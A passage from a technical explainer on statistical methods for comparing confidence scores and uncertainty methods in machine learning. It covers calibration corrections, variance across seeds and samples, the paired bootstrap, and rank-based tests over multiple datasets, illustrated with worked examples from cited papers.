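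The result also holds for a score that, unlike A, varies its confidence between outputs. The perfectly calibrated score from the first section, which assigned 0.95 to 800 outputs and 0.70 to 200, also has 90% accuracy. Reweighting the outputs to bring accuracy down to 60% divides the odds of being right by six at every confidence level. Accuracy falls to 76% in the first group and 28% in the second, and the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.27. The error would stay at zero only if the score assigned 1 to every correct output and 0 to every incorrect one.

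Yang and colleagues state that the method assumes a change in accuracy would not alter how confidence is distributed among right answers or among wrong ones. A well-calibrated model breaks this assumption, because if it faced harder questions and was right only 60% of the time, its confidence would fall to match.

Matching outcomes has a similar flaw. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A has 90% confidence in each answer and gets 90 right. Model B has 60% confidence in each and gets 60 right, all on questions A also got right. Both are perfectly calibrated on the full set. Matching keeps the 70 questions on which they share an outcome, 60 right and 10 wrong, so each model's accuracy on this subset is 86%. A's calibration error is now 0.04 and B's is 0.26. Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default and matching as a check, and found that in 79% of cases the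 two agreed on whether the ranking reversed. But both methods select or weight answers by whether they were right, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Having the models judge the same pool of answers avoids this problem, but it tests how well a model judges those answers, not how reliable its confidence is in its own.

The original comparison is the right one for a user who wants to know whether "90% sure" means right 90% of the time. If two models always claim certainty, that user is better served by the one that is right 90% of the time than by the one that is right 60% of the time. The corrected comparisons are more informative about how a model's confidence differs between its right and wrong answers. Reporting the average confidence for right and wrong answers separately would show this directly, without calling it calibration.

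It is unknown how many of the 265 reversals come from the correction itself. The large Qwen model was already overconfident before reweighting, so its case is not purely an artifact of reweighting. The problem does not arise when comparing scores computed from the same answers of one fixed model, because their accuracy is equal and every weight is one. Yang and colleagues leave open whether their corrected rankings would help choose a model for abstaining or routing queries.

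## When is a difference between two methods more than noise?

In the first section's example, one confidence score caught 60 of 100 errors in 200 reviews and another caught 70. The second score is better on those 1,000 outputs, but the first might have done better on a different 1,000. If chance alone could have reversed the ranking of two methods on either of two benchmarks, a reversal between the benchmarks is weak evidence about the methods.

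Four things usually vary by chance in such a comparison, and an experimenter can repeat each of them separately.

| What varies | How to repeat it | What the repeats can show |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Collect more items, or resample the existing ones | Whether these two trained systems would keep their order on more inputs of the same kind |
| Training sample | Train both methods on other samples | Whether the methods would keep their order for someone with other data of the same kind |
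| Random seed | Train again on the same data with new starting weights | Whether the order depends on a lucky training run |
| Tuning | Search for the best settings again | Whether the order depends on a lucky search |

All of these repeats are within one dataset, so they don't measure how much the ranking of methods varies between datasets.

### How large is each source?

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured sources of variance in benchmark results by changing one at a time, on five tasks involving photographs, text and protein fragments. Resampling the data caused the most variance. New starting weights usually caused less than half as much, and new searches for settings caused about as much as new weights. Many papers vary only the starting weights between runs, so their error bars leave out the larger variance from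 resampling the data.

Even the variation between seeds may come mostly from the choice of test items. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seeds. Their test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be about 0.03 on unlimited similar images. As a check, he split the test set in half and found that the quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by 0.02 points.

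This result does not hold for shifted data, where Jordan found real differences in accuracy between seeds. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found the same for probes on language models. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio on science questions for probes on a middle layer and the top layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Probe | Training data | One seed | Average of five seeds | Standard deviation |
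|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Middle layer | Other datasets, some with the same task | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Middle layer | Other tasks only | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Top layer | Same dataset | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Top layer | Other datasets, some with the same task | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Top layer | Other tasks only | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.18 |

With one seed, the top-layer probe trained on other tasks seems much worse than chance, but over five seeds it performs at about chance. The middle-layer probe still leads over five seeds, though its lead shrinks from 0.68 to 0.31, and a smaller lead might have disappeared. Studies of ranking reversals therefore need the most seeds on shifted data, where each training run takes as much compute as it does elsewhere.

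The evidence on tuning is mixed. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that retuning for each of 100 combinations of data and seed made no substantial difference, but it tested this on only one dataset. Tuning probably matters more when it relies on very few errors, as in the CAMELYON experiment, where the choice of learning rate depended on about four errors.

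Language models add another source, because they can give different answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between answers to one question

Rerunning a benchmark on the same questions shows how much scores vary because a model's answers change between runs, but not how much they depend on which questions were chosen. Suppose each of two models gives the same answers on every run, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52. Every rerun would show the same two-question lead, although another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

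### The paired bootstrap

Few researchers can collect a new test set for every comparison, so they usually estimate this noise by resampling the one they have. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) describes the standard procedure, called the paired bootstrap. For two confidence scores and a test set of n items, it works as follows:

1. Compute both scores for every item and record whether each output is right.
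2. Draw n items at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the metric for both scores on the drawn items and subtract one result from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Sort the differences and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the difference is larger than the choice of test items would plausibly produce. The procedure is "paired" because step 3 uses the same items for both scores. Items that are hard for both scores affect both results, so much of their effect cancels in the subtraction.

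More of the noise cancels when the two scores fail on more of the same items. In the opening example, the scores leave 40 and 30 silent failures. The table shows two possible cases of overlap between these failures, with both thresholds fixed and a normal approximation instead of resampling.

| | Few failures in common | Many failures in common |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failures with both scores | 20 | 28 |
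| Only with the first score | 20 | 12 |
| Only with the second score | 10 | 2 |
| Difference | 10 | 10 |
| 95% interval, paired | −1 to 21 | 3 to 17 |
| 95% interval, unpaired | −6 to 26 | −6 to 26 |

The lead of 10 could still be noise in the first case but probably isn't in the second, even though the totals are the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires a paired analysis, which readers can't do from the totals alone, so benchmarks would be more useful if they published results for each item.

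Wang shows that on HumanEval's 164 programming exercises, two typical models need to differ in accuracy by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to detect the difference, and by about 8 for a paired test. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers to each exercise lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. These figures are for accuracy and may not carry over to failure AUROC, which also depends on how many errors there are to rank.

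For AUROC, the paired DeLong test uses a formula instead of bootstrap resampling. Unlike the bootstrap, it requires both methods' predictions to be correct on the same inputs. Two scores computed from one classifier meet this requirement, but methods that change the classifier usually don't.

The bootstrap also assumes the items are independent. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) warns that resampling single items can understate the noise when many of them involve the same person, and recommends resampling whole people as the more cautious option. If each patient contributes 10 images, and the differences between the two scores correlate at 0.5 within a patient, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as it would be for independent images, so the correct interval is more than twice as wide. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a study of heart-rhythm detection, resampled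 15,377 segments of pulse recordings and cautions that its intervals do not cover variation between participants.

Differences can also appear by chance when researchers make many comparisons. In 20 comparisons of equally good scores, about one of the 95% intervals will exclude zero. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two confidence scores across several models and datasets without correcting for this, so it describes its intervals as exploratory.

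Since step 1 uses models that are already trained, the interval applies only to those models. This is enough for an operator who has one fixed classifier and wants to choose between the MSP and the maximum logit. Bouthillier and colleagues make a similar point about models bought through an online service, where the test data are the only remaining source of variation. Someone who will train a new model, or retrain the old one every month, also needs to know how the comparison varies with the training data.

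### Fifty training samples for each comparison

In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on five regression datasets, drawing the training sample repeatedly. One dataset was synthetic, and the four real ones covered the energy efficiency of buildings, the strength of concrete, the movement of a robot arm (Kin8nm) and the resistance of yacht hulls.

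The six methods were Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, Bayes By Backprop, a single Gaussian network, conformal prediction, and SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights that a network passes through late in training. All used small networks with two hidden layers.

For each dataset, Zhan and colleagues set aside 30% of the records as a fixed test set. From the rest, they drew 50 random samples of 30 records, trained every method on each sample and tested it on the fixed set. They repeated this with samples of 50, 100, 200 and 500 records where the dataset was large enough.

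Their main metric was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how well a predicted distribution fits the true value y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the predicted probability that the value is at most z, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if the true value y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS adds up the squared difference between the two over every cutoff z, using the same kind of squared error as the Brier score. It is low for a narrow prediction around the true value and high for one that is wrong or needlessly wide.

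This gives 50 results per method at each size. Zhan and colleagues analyzed them with a hierarchical model, in which yₘᵢ is the CRPS of method m on training sample i:

yₘᵢ ~ Normal(μₘ + γᵢ, σₘ²)

γᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ_γ²)

μₘ ~ Normal(μ₀, τ²)

The first line splits each result into the method's long-run average μₘ, an effect γᵢ of the training sample, and noise whose standard deviation σₘ can differ between methods. An unlucky sample raises γᵢ for all methods, so the effect cancels in the difference between two methods, just as the effect of a hard test item does in the paired bootstrap. The third line assumes that the methods' averages come from a common distribution, which pulls poorly measured averages toward the others.

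Fitting the model produces thousands of plausible sets of values for these quantities. The probability that method A is better than method B is the share of sets in which μ_A is lower than μ_B. The table shows this probability for dropout against ensembles.

| Training records | Energy | Concrete | Yacht | Kin8nm | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
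| 100 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | – | 0.95 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the synthetic data, ensembles are almost certainly better with 30 training records and dropout is almost certainly better with 50. On the Energy data, dropout leads with small samples and ensembles lead with 200 records. Both reversals are too large to attribute to random variation between training samples.

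The probabilities do not measure how much a reversal matters, however. On Energy, the average CRPS with 30 records is 0.159 for dropout and 0.212 for ensembles, while with 200 records it is 0.095 and 0.090. Always using dropout would therefore give a regret of 0.005 at 200 records, while always using ensembles would give a regret of 0.053 at 30 records, about ten times as much.

The 0.45 for Concrete at 200 records should also be read alongside the averages, which are nearly tied at 0.423 for dropout and 0.422 for ensembles. Given the spread of the 50 results, the true difference is probably no more than about 0.02 in either direction. An operator could reasonably pick whichever method takes less compute to run.

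### A certain order that a rerun may not show

On the synthetic data with 50 training records, the probability that dropout has the better average over many training samples is 1.000. But most people have only one training sample, and Zhan and colleagues calculate that the probability of dropout coming out ahead on a single new sample is only 72%.

To calculate the second, one needs the standard deviation of the difference in a new experiment:

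σ_pred² = Var(μ_A − μ_B) + σ_A² + σ_B²

The first term is the remaining uncertainty about the averages, and the other two are the noise of a single run of each method. If the true difference is Δ, the new experiment shows the right order with probability Φ(Δ/σ_pred), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The minimum detectable difference is the Δ for which this probability reaches a chosen level, here 80%:

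minimum detectable difference = z × σ_pred, with Φ(z) = 0.80

With 50 records, the observed difference of 0.015 is below the minimum detectable difference of 0.021, so a single rerun is not reliable enough by this standard. The paper's appendix gives z as 1.28, which is the value for 90%, but the correct value for 80% is 0.84. With z = 0.84, σ_pred is 0.021/0.84 = 0.025 and Φ(0.015/0.025) is about 0.73, which matches the reported 72% apart from rounding. With z = 1.28, the probability would have been 82%. The mistake therefore seems to be confined to the appendix.

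The order of the averages is so certain because averaging over 50 training samples divides the noise by √50, from about 0.025 to 0.0035, and the difference of 0.015 is more than four times that. Averaging over two new training samples would give the right order about 80% of the time, and averaging over eight would give it about 95% of the time.

Bouthillier and colleagues had earlier proposed a rule built on almost the same probability. They train both methods k times, use the same data split for both each time, and count how often A beats B:

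P(A beats B) = (number of runs in which A beats B) / k

Resampling the k pairs gives a 95% interval for this share. They accept A as better if the interval lies entirely above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. The first condition guards against chance, and the second rejects differences too small to matter. In simulations, the rule wrongly accepted an improvement about 5% of the time and missed a real one about 30% of the time. When single runs were compared instead, these error rates were about 10% and 75%.

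The second condition requires only that the data not rule out a win rate of 0.75. If dropout had won 36 of 50 runs (72%), the interval would go from about 0.60 to 0.84 and dropout would pass. To be confident that A wins at least three runs in four, an operator would have to require the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.75.

The number of runs needed rises steeply as two methods get closer in performance. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that 29 pairs of runs are enough to reliably detect a true probability of 0.75 that one method beats the other. By the same formula, detecting a probability of 0.60 takes about 180 pairs, and 0.55 takes more than 700. Many published comparisons of confidence scores use three to five training runs, which is enough to establish only large differences.

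### What 50 samples from one pool leave out

Zhan and colleagues treat the 50 training samples as independent in their analysis. For Concrete, they drew each sample of 500 from the same pool of 721 records, so any two samples share about 347 records on average, or 69% of each. They write that their choice of seeds prevents overlap, but different seeds only make the samples different, and 50 samples of 500 with no overlap would require 25,000 records.

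Bouthillier and colleagues give the formula for what such dependence does. If single runs have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the average of k runs has variance

σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k

The second term hardly shrinks as k grows. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, 50 runs give about as much information as three independent ones. The probability of 0.95 for Concrete at 500 records therefore describes samples from those 721 records reasonably well, but it is too high for a new batch of concrete. The problem is much smaller for Kin8nm, where two samples of 500 from a pool of 5,734 share only about 9% of their records.

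The fixed test sets cause a similar problem. All 50 results for Yacht come from the same 93 test records, so repeating the training does not show whether the methods would rank in the same order on other hulls. A paired bootstrap over the test records would have accounted for this source of variation too.

The test records for Concrete may come from a different distribution than the training records. Conformal prediction should reach about 90% interval coverage if both come from the same distribution, and it does on Kin8nm. On Concrete, it reaches only 59% with 500 training records. Zhan and colleagues do not explain this, but they may have split the file in its original order, with the later records describing different mixtures. If so, the Concrete column of the table compares the methods under distribution shift as well as with little data.

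Bouthillier and colleagues unexpectedly found that tuning once and then varying everything else at random gave a much better estimate than varying only the starting weights, because it made the runs less correlated. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for a hundred separately tuned runs. On some tasks the runs that shared tuning gave nearly as precise an estimate, but on others a hundred of them were worth as few as two separately tuned runs.

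Adding samples and seeds can make a comparison more certain on the dataset tested, but not on other datasets. For example, with 50 training records, the probability that dropout is better than ensembles is 1.00 on Energy and 0.01 on Yacht.

### Repeating the split for OOD detectors

Repeated splits are harder to design for OOD detection because some detectors train on sample outliers. If images of the same OOD class appeared in both training and testing, the class would no longer be unfamiliar. In *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) propose a form of cross-validation that avoids this by splitting the OOD images by class, so that each OOD class is in only one fold. The familiar images are split so that every fold contains all the familiar classes in the same proportions.

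When the classes form a hierarchy, such as breeds within species, the familiar folds include every breed and the OOD folds draw from every larger group. Otherwise a detector might flag a known species because its breed was missing from training, or be tested only on OOD animals that look nothing like the familiar ones.

To test the procedure, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues ran eight detectors on 11 pairs of datasets with a vision transformer. As a reference, they repeated each experiment with 100 random splits. They ran the cross-validation ten times and checked whether it found the same significant differences. In the reference, 19 of the 28 pairs of detectors differed significantly in the share of OOD images they detected at a 5% false alarm rate. The cross-validation found each of these differences in an average of 9.8 of the ten runs.

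For the other nine pairs, it reported a difference in two of the ten runs on average, or 18 false alarms in total. Of these, 15 came from two pairs whose p-values in the reference were 0.059 and 0.074, just above the limit of 0.05. The procedures disagree mainly about borderline cases, where a slight change in the evidence can move the p-value across the limit.

The training sets in cross-validation also overlap. With five folds, any two share 75% of their data, and Bouthillier and colleagues warn that this overlap makes the results look more stable than they are. Agreement with results from 100 splits of the same datasets doesn't rule this out, because the training sets in those splits overlap too.

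Some rankings reverse between dataset pairs even when detection rates are averaged over all 100 splits. Without sample outliers, the Mahalanobis score detected an average of 77% of CIFAR-100 images when CIFAR-10 was familiar, compared with 49% for NNGuide, which adjusts a classifier's confidence by the similarity of an input to its nearest training examples. When CIFAR-100 was familiar and the OOD images were handwritten letters, the Mahalanobis score detected 25% and NNGuide 36%. More splits of the same data would be unlikely to remove this reversal.

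## How should many methods be compared over many datasets?

Repeated training runs can show which method is better on one dataset, but most benchmarks cover several datasets and many methods. Averaging the raw results works badly because some datasets are much harder than others. In FD-Shifts, the transformer's MSP has an AURC of 0.09 errors per 1,000 on familiar CAMELYON data and 238 on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 images added, so their average would depend almost entirely on the CIFAR-100 result. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends comparing ranks instead, with a procedure that researchers still use.

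### The Friedman test

The procedure ranks k methods within each of N datasets, with 1 for the best, and averages each method's ranks. If the methods are equivalent, every mean rank Rⱼ should be close to (k + 1)/2. The Friedman statistic measures how far the mean ranks are from this value:

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · [Σⱼ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

The statistic is zero if all mean ranks are equal and reaches its maximum, N(k − 1), if the methods rank in the same order on every dataset. The table applies it to five of the AURC results (multiplied by 1,000) that Jaeger and colleagues report for the transformer.

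| Test condition | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar | 86.1 | 111 | 188 | 1, 2, 3 |
| BREEDS, familiar | 1.89 | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1, 2, 3 |
| CAMELYON, familiar | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1.23 | 1, 2, 3 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 added | 238 | 226 | 219 | 3, 2, 1 |
| SVHN, held-out classes | 147 | 146 | 124 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Mean rank | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | |

The Friedman statistic is 5 × (1.8² + 2.0² + 2.2² − 12) = 0.4, out of a possible 10. Three equivalent scores would produce a value at least this large 95% of the time, so the test gives no evidence that they differ. But the scores rank in the same order on all three familiar datasets and in the opposite order in both new-class tests. The Friedman test does not detect this pattern because it compares mean ranks, and opposite orders largely cancel in the mean. On the familiar datasets alone, the statistic reaches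 its maximum of 6, which would happen by chance once in 36 times.

These five conditions were chosen deliberately, and the order under new-class shift varies more than they show. On iWildCam with new species, the MSP ranks first, with an AURC of 267 against 271 for the maximum logit and 360 for Mahalanobis. When SVHN images are added to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the maximum logit ranks first and Mahalanobis last. The MSP leads more consistently on familiar data. With CIFAR-100 and SVHN added to the three familiar datasets in the table, it ranks first on all five, and the statistic is 8.4. A value at least this large has a 0.9% probability of occurring by chance.

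Like Kendall's tau, ranks don't reflect the size of the differences between methods. The maximum logit's lead of 1 on SVHN's held-out classes counts as much as the MSP's lead of 25 on iWildCam.

Statistical software usually compares the Friedman statistic with a chi-squared distribution, which Demšar considers accurate enough only with more than about ten datasets and five methods. Demšar prefers a correction by Iman and Davenport, because the original test misses too many real differences:

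F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²)

In the example, F is 0.17, far below the 4.46 needed for significance at the 5% level.

### Critical differences

The Friedman test can show that some methods differ, but finding out which ones takes a post-hoc test. In the Nemenyi test, two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q · √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

The factor q grows with the number of methods, to allow for the larger number of pairs. Comparing ten methods on ten datasets requires a gap of 4.3 ranks at the 5% level, and using 40 datasets reduces this to 2.1.

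A critical-difference diagram places the methods along a line by mean rank and uses a bar to join those that do not differ significantly. Demšar warns against taking a bar as evidence that the methods are equally good. In his example, four versions of a decision-tree learner compared on 14 datasets have mean ranks of 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14. The Friedman test finds a difference at the 5% level, but the Nemenyi test can't identify any pair that differs because the largest gap, 1.18, is smaller than the critical difference of 1.25.

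At the 10% level, the critical difference falls to 1.12. The version at 3.14 is then significantly worse than the two best, while the version at 2.89 does not differ significantly from any of the others. Demšar writes that it makes no sense to say this version belongs to both groups. The correct conclusion is that the data are insufficient to place it in either.

Differences are easier to detect with fewer comparisons. The version with an average rank of 3.14 is the untuned learner, and a researcher who only wants to know whether tuning helps can compare it with each of the three tuned versions instead of testing all six pairs. Holm's correction sorts the three p-values from smallest to largest, compares them in turn with 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stops at the first one that is too large. In Demšar's example the p-values are 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607, so two of the tuned versions are significantly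 better than the untuned learner at the 5% level.

### Groups of tied winners

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports groups of statistically tied winners instead of one best score. It compares 22 confidence scores on networks trained on four image datasets, using the Friedman test followed by Conover's test. It ranks the scores within each row of results, called a block.

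Nemenyi's formula assumes that every order of the methods is equally likely within a block, although the Friedman test has just rejected that assumption. Conover's test estimates the noise from the ranks themselves. Without ties, the standard error of a gap between two mean ranks is

SE = √(2 · [k(k + 1)(2k + 1)/6 − Σⱼ Rⱼ²] / ((N − 1)(k − 1)))

The bracket is zero if the order is the same in every block, so even small gaps become significant when the order is consistent. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier illustrate their method with six scores for catching errors on familiar CIFAR-10 images. Their 15 blocks are five runs of each of three ways of training a network.

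| Score | Mean rank | Statistically tied with |
|---|---|---|
| GEN (a generalized entropy) | 1.67 | Learned confidence |
| Learned confidence | 2.20 | GEN, MSP |
| MSP | 3.07 | Learned confidence, CTM |
| CTM (similarity to class weights) | 3.93 | MSP, fDBD |
| fDBD (distance to class boundaries) | 4.60 | CTM |
| Energy | 5.53 | None |

Conover's formula gives a standard error of 0.44, so gaps above about 0.87 are significant. This formula reproduces all of the published groups. The paper's appendix instead gives Nemenyi's standard error, 0.68, which would tie energy with fDBD. The full Nemenyi test would require a gap of 1.95 and would tie the MSP with GEN.

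Two scores can each be tied with a third and still differ significantly from each other. GEN and the MSP are both tied with learned confidence, but GEN is significantly better than the MSP. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore look for sets in which every pair is tied and to which no other score can be added. Their top layer is the set with the best average rank, here GEN and learned confidence. Lower layers come only from sets that share no member with a layer above. This rule leaves fDBD out of every layer, even though it ranks above energy, which has a layer to itself.

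The 22 scores form 231 pairs, and the main analysis tests each pair at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. If all the scores were equally good, about 12 pairs would still differ significantly on average, and each false difference can remove a good score from the winning group. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied Holm's correction, the average winning group grew from 2.8 to 5.0 scores. Of the 48 groups for OOD data, 34 gained members and none lost any. An operator can use the published groups as a list of candidates, but a score's absence from them isn't enough reason to rule it out.

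The choice of blocks determines what the p-values mean. In the example with six scores, the Friedman test has a p-value below 10⁻⁸, but all 15 blocks come from CIFAR-10, so the result is not evidence about other datasets. In the main analysis, the AURC and AUGRC results of the same networks form separate blocks, although the two metrics usually produce similar orders. This overlap can inflate the Friedman statistic. Copying every block, for example, would double the statistic without adding any evidence.

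Mixing kinds of shift can also enlarge the group of tied winners, as opposite rankings did in the FD-Shifts example. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found eight tied winners when they divided the OOD datasets only into near and far. When they added a middle category, they found one winner for the middle datasets and two for the far datasets. The two analyses use partly different datasets, so the categories may not explain the whole change.

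### Dependence on the pool

A method's mean rank depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that this can change the test's conclusion about two methods whose results stay the same. In their example, A and B each win on 10 of 20 datasets, and the winner always has 80% accuracy and the loser 50%. Compared alone, they are tied, with a p-value of 1. The table adds three other methods.

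| Method | Accuracy on datasets 1–10 (rank) | Accuracy on datasets 11–20 (rank) | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (5) | 80% (3) | 4.0 |
| B | 80% (1) | 50% (4) | 2.5 |
| C | 55% (4) | 45% (5) | 4.5 |
| D | 60% (3) | 85% (2) | 2.5 |
| E | 65% (2) | 90% (1) | 1.5 |

The gap between A and B is now 1.5 ranks, which exceeds the threshold of 1.4, so B is significantly better than A. Three methods rank between them when B wins, but none do when A wins.

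This can happen in an ordinary paper. Suppose researchers compare a new method and three slightly weaker variants of it with an existing method on 20 datasets. The new method comes first on 10 datasets and second to the existing method on the other 10. The existing method comes last on the 10 datasets it loses, because the variants beat it too. The mean ranks of the new and existing methods are 1.5 and 3.0, again a significant difference. Benchmarks of confidence scores often contain groups of similar methods, such as the eight softmax- and logit-based scores for the transformer in FD-Shifts.

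Comparing more methods can also make a test miss a real difference. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues with 20 datasets, method B was better than method A, and a test of those two alone detected the difference 94% of the time. When three much better methods were added, the mean-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time. It missed the difference because A and B only swapped ranks with each other, while the test's threshold was set for ranks that vary over all five places.

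Real data showed the same dependence. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes on 54 datasets, each time including a different pair from five other classifiers. The two versions differed significantly with seven of the ten possible pairs. Conover's test also uses mean ranks, so adding or removing scores could change the winning groups of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier.

### Comparing two methods at a time

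Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of methods separately with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and correcting for the number of pairs. The test ranks the datasets by the absolute difference between the two methods, then adds up the ranks of the datasets on which each method won. If the methods are equivalent, the two sums should be similar. For the two versions of naive Bayes, the p-value is 0.0002 in every pool.

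The signed-rank test compares two methods without being affected by the other methods, but it requires differences that are comparable across datasets. The table shows its results for the MSP and Mahalanobis in the five FD-Shifts conditions, once using differences in AURC and once using ratios.

| Test condition | Better score | Difference (rank) | Ratio of worse to better (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
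| iWildCam, familiar | MSP | 101.9 (5) | 2.2 (3) |
| BREEDS, familiar | MSP | 2.8 (2) | 2.5 (4) |
| CAMELYON, familiar | MSP | 1.1 (1) | 13.7 (5) |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 added | Mahalanobis | 19 (3) | 1.09 (1) |
| SVHN, held-out classes | Mahalanobis | 23 (4) | 1.19 (2) |
| Sum of ranks, MSP to Mahalanobis | | 8 to 7 | 12 to 3 |

The methods are almost tied when compared by differences, but the MSP is well ahead when compared by ratios. Neither result is significant, and no result could be with only five datasets, because even winning on all five gives a two-sided p-value of 1/16. The difference is more relevant for an operator whose losses grow with each silent failure, because ratios give more weight to easy datasets, where a large relative improvement may prevent very few errors.

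The sign test only counts wins, so it needs neither comparable differences nor a fixed pool, but it misses more real differences. Researchers sometimes count only wins that are statistically significant on the individual dataset. Demšar objects that if A beat B on all 1,000 independent datasets, but never significantly, this practice would count no wins, even though chance could hardly explain the result.

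*Time for a Change* (Benavoli et al., 2017), which Demšar later co-wrote, argues that researchers should replace significance tests with Bayesian analysis. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the methods are equivalent. A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that one method is better, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

A Bayesian comparison can also use a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. Suppose A leads B by 1 percentage point on average over 10 datasets, the lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the operator doesn't care about differences under half a point. With no prior preference for either method and the standard deviation taken as known, there is a 79% probability that A's true average lead is more than half a point, a 21% probability that the methods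 are practically equivalent, and a 1% probability that B is better by more than half a point. A significance test can't give the probability of equivalence, because failure to find a difference may only mean there were too few datasets. The operator has to choose the region before seeing the results, since a wide enough region makes any two methods equivalent.

### Intervals for ranks

Leaderboards usually print each rank as a single number. Foucart, Elskens and Decaestecker (2025), in *Ranking the scores of algorithms with confidence*, describe how to turn pairwise tests into an interval. Among m methods, a method's rank lies between

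1 + (number of significantly better methods) and m − (number of significantly worse methods)

In the example with six scores, Holm's correction changes only one verdict, making energy and fDBD tied. The intervals are then 1–2 for GEN, 1–3 for learned confidence, 2–4 for the MSP, 3–5 for CTM, 4–6 for fDBD and 5–6 for energy. These intervals take up less space than a list of overlapping groups and show at once which scores might be best.

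Foucart and colleagues tested several ways of building such intervals on simulated competitions. They recommend the Iman–Davenport test followed by signed-rank tests with Holm's correction, which kept false differences below 5%. They advise against a bootstrap that resamples the test cases and records how often each method gets each rank. It produced false differences in about 30% of simulations with five equally good methods and in more than 90% with ten.

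The width of the intervals also depends on what counts as a unit. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 language models by accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. They used 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and asked each question with 100 different prompts.

| Unit | Number of units | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | One rank for every model |
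| Prompt | 100 | Similar to those for single answers |
| Subject | 57 | Overlapping, with three models that could be fourth |

The average lead of one model over another is the same in all three analyses, and only its standard error changes. The intervals are wider for subjects because the models' order varies more between subjects than between prompts. The smaller number of units does not explain the difference, since the intervals were still narrow with 57 prompts. Someone who will ask about new subjects needs the widest intervals, and for confidence scores the equivalent of a subject is a dataset.

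When Neuhof and Benjamini also treated models within 2 percentage points of each other as equivalent, the intervals overlapped whichever unit they used. In another analysis, they dropped 27 subjects on which almost all the models were tied. This makes differences easier to detect, but the resulting ranks apply only to the kinds of subject on which models differ.

### Predicting the next dataset

All these tests and intervals concern the average over datasets, while an operator has to choose a method for one new dataset. A random-effects model treats the datasets as draws from a population in which A's lead varies. If dᵢ is A's lead over B on dataset i,

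dᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

where μ is the average lead and τ its standard deviation between datasets. The probability that B wins on a new dataset is then

P(d < 0) = Φ(−μ/τ)

With a lead of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2, the probability that the order reverses on a new dataset is Φ(−0.5), or 0.31. Testing more datasets makes the estimates of μ and τ more precise but does not change this probability. The table adds the region of practical equivalence to the example.

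| | Average lead, 10 tested | Average lead, 100 tested | Lead on the next dataset, 10 tested | Lead on the next dataset, 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better by more than 0.5 points | 79% | 99% | 59% | 60% |
| Practically equivalent | 21% | 1% | 17% | 17% |
| B better by more than 0.5 points | 1% | 0% | 24% | 23% |

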